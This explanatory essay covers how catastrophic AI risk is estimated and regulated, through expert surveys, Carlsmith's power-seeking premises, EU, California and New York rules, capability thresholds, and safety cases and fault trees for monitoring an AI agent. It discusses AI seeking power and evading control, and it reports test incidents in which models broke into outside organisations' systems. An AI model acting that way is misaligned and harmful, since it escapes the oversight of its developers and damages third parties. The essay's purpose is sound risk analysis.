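The correlation could make a large difference. Suppose part of each category's 10% comes from a single shared catastrophe that would count in all 18. If the shared catastrophe has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 64%. If the shared catastrophe has a 9% chance, it falls to 25%. Some overlap is certain, since Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance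 for the highest single category, so overlap alone can't bring it below 21.5%.

### Where the gap comes from

The two groups also answered different questions. In the MIT survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the same scale, such as global democratic collapse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions, but a large enough financial loss would count even if nobody died.

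The financial threshold is low compared with the one for deaths. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000. AIRO also tracks smaller disasters, for which it treats $220 billion as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. One expert in the MIT survey thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years without anything most people would call a catastrophe.

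LEAP's results show roughly how much the definition matters, because the institute also asked the panel about a smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. Changing the definition therefore raises the same panel's estimate from 0.3% to about 16%, a factor of more than 50. That leaves a factor of five between 16% and 85%, most of which could come from treating overlapping categories as independent.

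This comparison is rough because the surveys cover different outcomes. Fifty deaths would not count as catastrophic in the MIT survey, and the collapse of democracy might not count in LEAP's question. LEAP also reports medians, while the MIT survey reports means. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is 6.9%. A few very worried experts can therefore raise the MIT figures without affecting LEAP's.

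Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Those in the MIT survey rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed at length the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. This is a thirtieth of the LEAP experts' later figure, although four years of AI progress may explain some of the difference. For LEAP's smaller event by 2050, however, superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the experts, 70% compared with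 62%.

Splitting the question into categories and levels of harm probably raised the MIT estimates too. The estimates for the categories didn't have to add up to a plausible total, and people tend to give more probability to possibilities that are listed separately. The five levels of harm may have mattered even more than the 24 categories. An even split across the levels would give "catastrophic" 20%, so an expert who thought catastrophe impossible but moved a quarter of the way toward an even split would answer 5%. The average estimate for "catastrophic" was at least 5% in every category, even with pragmatic measures in place. This suggests that the levels affected the answers, but a minority of alarmed experts could produce the same averages.

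The survey can't separate these effects. Researchers could do so by asking half of a panel for the chance of catastrophic harm from each category and the other half for the chance of it from any of them, with the same definition of catastrophic harm for both halves.

People in the car experiment underestimated "all other problems", but not everyone who works from a list underestimates what it leaves out. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of many kinds of catastrophe, it included a category for "Probably not thinking of some stuff". One member remarked that this category was among the most probable sources of catastrophe on the list, even though the group had tried to catalogue everything.

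### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposed estimate of catastrophe from AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021. It concerns AI systems that gain power in ways their designers did not intend. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
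| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
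| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would more than double the original result, to 12%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warns that such calculations can commit the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which an analyst makes almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, don't fully account for what the success of earlier stages would imply, and forget that the outcome could happen without some of the stages. The standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican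 nomination, which he did win. At 50% for each stage, his chance came to just under 2%.

The example is weaker than it looks, since one in fifty such forecasts should fail even if the method is perfect. Carlsmith also stated the premises as conditional probabilities, so a critic has to argue that he estimated them badly, which is partly a disagreement about AI. Someone who thinks each of the first five premises is 90% likely can reach 56% with the same six steps.

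Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps lowers the estimate for whichever outcome the analyst describes as a chain. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires three things to go right, each with a probability of 80%. The chance of avoiding it is then 51%, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. An analyst who also gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from a chain of steps leading to it has good reason to distrust both estimates, so writing out the chain for the opposite outcome is a useful check.

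The objection about missing routes seems the soundest. The six premises don't cover a catastrophe that people cause deliberately with AI, for example, so their product is not an estimate of all AI risk. But there's little sign that multiplying them made the answer unusually low. Carlsmith's original 5% by 2070 is above the LEAP experts' direct estimate of 2% by 2050 and equal to their estimate for 2100. The events differ, since people could lose power without dying, so this is only a loose comparison.

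### Are any of these numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. In October 2026 they reissued their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new foreword that says the estimates have become no more rigorous since. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic.

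One way to estimate the probability of a whole outcome is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. An insurer has to choose which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. This can work for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgment, which may be only a guess, though people tend to trust it more when it is stated as a number.

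They argue that a state should be able to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models, to the people who bear them, and that a number produced without a validated method can't provide that justification. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and is an author of its working paper.

When careful people have discussed a question at length and still give estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%, a government can't treat either figure as a measurement. But a government that ignores the risk is also relying on a judgment that the risk is small, and no validated method supports that judgment either. Kaplan and Garrick defined probability as a degree of belief so that analysts could openly state such judgments about events with no historical record.

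An unreliable estimate may also be good enough for some decisions. A 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 2.4 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' 0.01% amounts to 80,000. Either figure would justify a cheap precaution. But an unreliable estimate is not good enough for deciding on expensive measures that are worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%, the measures that most concern Narayanan and Kapoor.

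Harford suggests that AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses of money and life could partly make up for the lack of a track record, because people can observe those losses, which may be informative about larger ones. If the forecasts of smaller disasters prove accurate over several years, that should raise confidence in AIRO's method. Going from a $220 billion loss to the deaths of 800 million people would still be a large extrapolation, because the largest disasters may have different causes.

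The critique also applies to decomposed models. There is no record of how often powerful AI systems permanently disempower humanity, so the probability Carlsmith assigns to his fifth premise is as subjective as a direct guess at the overall probability. If it could be wrong by a factor of ten, so could the product of all six premises' probabilities, however well the other five are known.

Breaking the argument down helps meet the demand for reasons, because a citizen who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is wrong and why. It makes the conclusion more reliable only where the parts have records of their own. The Reactor Safety Study had such records for pumps and valves. SaferAI's models have similar records for the number of ransomware attacks and the damage they cause, but not yet for AI's uplift.

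## How do developers and regulators use decomposition when deciding on deployment?

Developers lack good records of uplift when they decide whether to release a new model. The European Union, California and New York now have rules on how the largest developers should assess catastrophic risk before making that decision. The rules differ in how much analysis they require, but none specifies how deep the analysis should go.

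### What the rules require

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Signatories must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they answer Kaplan and Garrick's three questions by developing scenarios, modeling how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. A signatory may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin.

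The code lets signatories decide how far to decompose a risk. Scenarios need an "appropriate" level of detail, and modelling methods must be "at least state-of-the-art". Estimates can be numbers or words, and a label such as "moderate" is enough. One company could therefore model an attack in ten steps and another in two, and both could report the result as a single word.

Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no agreed state of the art in AI risk modelling. The forum post *A call for better risk modelling* treats the vague wording as an opportunity, because researchers can raise the standard by developing better methods. That may work in time, but until experts agree on a method, a regulator would struggle to show that a shallow risk model breaks the code.

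California's SB 53 has a more precise top event. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law does not require them to model pathways or estimate a probability. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

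The law's precise definition of a catastrophe also excludes some serious harm. A thousand ransomware attacks that each did $2 million of damage would do $2 billion in total, but none would count as a catastrophe. An attack that criminals direct themselves with an AI model's help would not count either, because the law covers cyberattacks only when the AI model acts without meaningful oversight. Much of the harm in SaferAI's nine cyber risk models probably falls outside the definition.

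New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition and imposes similar duties. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each part of their framework. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. These fines make commitments enforceable, but they also give developers a reason not to promise deeper analysis than the law requires.

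| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk scenarios | Required, with "appropriate" detail | Not required | Not required |
| Probability of harm | Required, in numbers or words | Not required | Not required |
| Capability thresholds | Required for the four named risks | Developer must describe its own | Developer must describe its own in detail |
| Condition for release | Developer judges the risk acceptable | Developer publishes a summary of its assessment | Developer publishes a summary of its assessment |
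| Status in December 2026 | Commission has enforced the AI Act's rules for these models since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Enforcement has barely begun. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings by January, possibly over a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only the requests. Formal proceedings could give the first indication of how much analysis the Commission expects.

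New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Thresholds for capabilities

All three sets of rules build on what developers were already doing. In their safety frameworks, developers set thresholds for what a model can do, test whether a new model has reached them, and add safeguards if it has. For example, METR's template framework treats a model as unacceptable if it can carry out cyberattacks by itself on the scale of a state's operations, for roughly the cost of hiring people or less. The EU code likewise requires developers to define levels of risk by capability, and makes adding estimates of the risk itself optional.

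Murray and colleagues object that capability is only the source of the risk. In the earlier example, all 100 attackers used an AI model that made their attacks more likely to succeed, which added $66 million to the annual damage. If the developer restricts access so that only ten attackers can use the model, the damage rises by $6.6 million. The model's test scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which outcome to expect.

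A separate threshold for each skill can also miss the combined effect of small increases. In that example, the AI model made each of the four steps in the attack ten percentage points more likely to succeed. If the developer's threshold for each step were 15 points, the model would stay below all four while more than doubling the damage.

A capability test can sometimes settle the deployment question without a full risk model. Suppose amateurs can almost never complete one essential step by themselves. If the AI model gives them no help with that step, they will almost never succeed, however much it helps with the others, and nobody needs to estimate how many amateurs there are. In a fault tree, the step would be an AND-gate input whose probability is close to zero. A test result below the threshold can therefore be strong evidence of low risk, while a result above it mostly shows that the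 rest of the pathway needs analysis.

This reasoning fails if attackers can bypass the step or if the test underestimates the AI model's abilities. The EU code addresses the second problem by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out those abilities as the people who might misuse the model.

The choice of which capability to test also matters. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Rodriguez and colleagues used records of more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to help pick typical attacks. Experts identified the steps that took at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. This is a better way to choose what to test, but estimating the probability of harm would also require knowing how many more attacks people attempt when attacks take fewer resources.

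Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management. Normally, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and checks whether the estimated risk is within that limit. An aircraft manufacturer can compare a calculated failure rate with a limit of one per billion hours, but an AI developer that has measured only its model's capabilities has no comparable rate to check against a limit.

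### From several risks to one decision

Before release, a signatory of the EU code must send regulators a report justifying the release. In the report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what conditions would invalidate the justification. It must also judge the overall risk, but the code has no rule for combining the separate estimates.

Verbal ratings are hard to combine. Suppose a developer rates each of the four named risks "unlikely", by which it means a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If "unlikely" meant 0.1%, that chance would be about 0.4%. A regulator who sees only the four ratings can't tell which probability the developer meant.

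The code also doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that didn't bring out its full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been. AI developers have no record comparable to the decades of launch failures on which Benjamin and colleagues could base their multipliers for spacecraft.

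Developers can also skip some of the work by comparing a new model with an earlier one, which is essentially a black-box method. They can treat the new model as "similarly safe" if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, they foresee no materially different scenario, and they know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. They then don't need outside evaluators to test it. This is sensible for a slightly changed model, much as a plant's owner might rely on the record of an almost identical pump.

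But developers may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If each model in a series becomes the reference for the next, those increases could add up unnoticed. Ten successive increases of 2% compound to about 22%. Comparing every new model with the first one in the series would reveal the total increase.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer can justify deploying a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular context. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases in their research and governance. To build one, a developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps dividing these until there is direct evidence for each one.

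For the agent that maintains a company's databases, the main claim might be that it will delete needed data in no more than one task in 100,000. Four smaller claims would be enough to establish this:

- The agent issues a harmful command in at most one task in 1,000.
- The automated check stops at least 95% of those commands.
- The human approver stops at least 80% of the commands that the check misses.
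- No command can reach the database without passing both.

The third claim covers only the commands that the check misses, so the argument doesn't assume that the two safeguards fail independently. Each claim needs its own support. For the second, the company would have to argue that the harmful commands in its tests resemble the ones the agent issues in practice.

### Twenty claims at 99%

Real safety cases can need many more claims, and a little doubt about each adds up. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims, and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is

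0.99²⁰ = 0.818

or about 82%. The table shows how this changes with the number of claims:

| Claims | Confidence that all are true, at 99% each | Confidence needed in each for 99% overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.95% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.98% |

It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.95% confidence in a claim about an AI model. By the rule of three, an assessor relying on a track record would need about 6,000 similar claims that had all proved true.

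The 18% doubt is not an 18% chance of catastrophe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000 if the argument is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance is then

0.82 × 0.00001 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0018

or about one in 550. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Showing that the first figure is really one in a million would make almost no difference.

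Murray and colleagues note that earlier work on safety cases by Balesni and colleagues (2024) and Barrett and colleagues (2025) recognised this problem, and that simple ways of combining claims often assume independence. When every claim in a chain is necessary, assuming independence gives a probability close to the worst case. If 20 claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true must be between 80% and 99%. It reaches 99% if the claims are all true or all false together, which might nearly happen if they all depend on one test being valid.

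The opposite is true if the developer has two separate arguments for the same conclusion, either of which would be enough. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. But suppose both depend on testers having brought out the model's full abilities, and there is a 5% chance that they didn't. The chance then falls to about 95%, so the second argument adds about 5 percentage points instead of 9.

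One reply to the problem is to estimate the risk instead of trying to prove that it is low. Barrett and colleagues proposed a safety case that combines evidence about threats and about how well safeguards work into an overall risk estimate. If a safeguard turns out to stop 90% of attacks instead of 95%, the estimate goes up, whereas a conventional safety case that relied on the 95% figure would fail.

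Murray and colleagues accept that their own risk models have some of the same difficulty. They think they can still make high-confidence claims about total risk, because they give each factor a range and combine the ranges by simulation. This works partly because the claims can be weaker. A team can be more confident that annual damage will stay below $1 billion than below $100 million.

But the simulation only reflects the uncertainties included in it. If it gives 95% confidence that damage will stay below some limit, but there is a 10% chance that the risk model omits an important pathway, the evidence guarantees only about 86% confidence (0.9 × 0.95). SaferAI's cyber models set the probability of unlisted pathways to zero, so their results leave out this uncertainty.

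### Safety cases and fault trees

A fault tree breaks an accident into causes, while a safety case breaks a conclusion into reasons for believing it, so each can reveal what the other leaves out. In a fault tree for the database agent, the automated check is a box with a 5% probability of failure. The 5% depends on the assumption that the test commands were realistic, but the tree has no box for it. In a safety case, that assumption is a claim, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of it.

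On the other hand, a safety case doesn't rank the dangers. Its claims may all be necessary to the argument, but some would lead to far more harm than others if they were false. If the check missed 10% of harmful commands instead of 5%, the number of deletions would double. It would also double if 1% of harmful commands bypassed both safeguards, although 1% sounds like a much smaller flaw. An analyst would have to calculate the probabilities, as in a fault tree, to see that the two are equally serious.

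An analyst building a fault tree assumes that an accident has happened and looks for ways it could have come about, whereas someone writing a safety case assumes that the system is safe and looks for support. Assuming safety makes it easier to overlook contrary evidence, especially if the writer works for the company that wants to release the model. A developer could reduce this problem by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe.

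Neither method ensures completeness. Murray and colleagues suggest using the results of risk modelling as evidence in a safety case, for example to support a claim that the developer has identified all the key hazards. Including the claim in a safety case at least lets a reviewer challenge it.

In 2026, Anthropic ran tests of hacking skills with an internet connection open by mistake. The case shows how fault trees and safety cases could work together. A fault tree would have included the open connection as the failure of the only barrier, so an analyst could have seen that one configuration error was enough to expose outside systems. A safety case would have required evidence for the claim that "the test environment has no internet access". Either method could have prompted someone to check the connection before the tests began.
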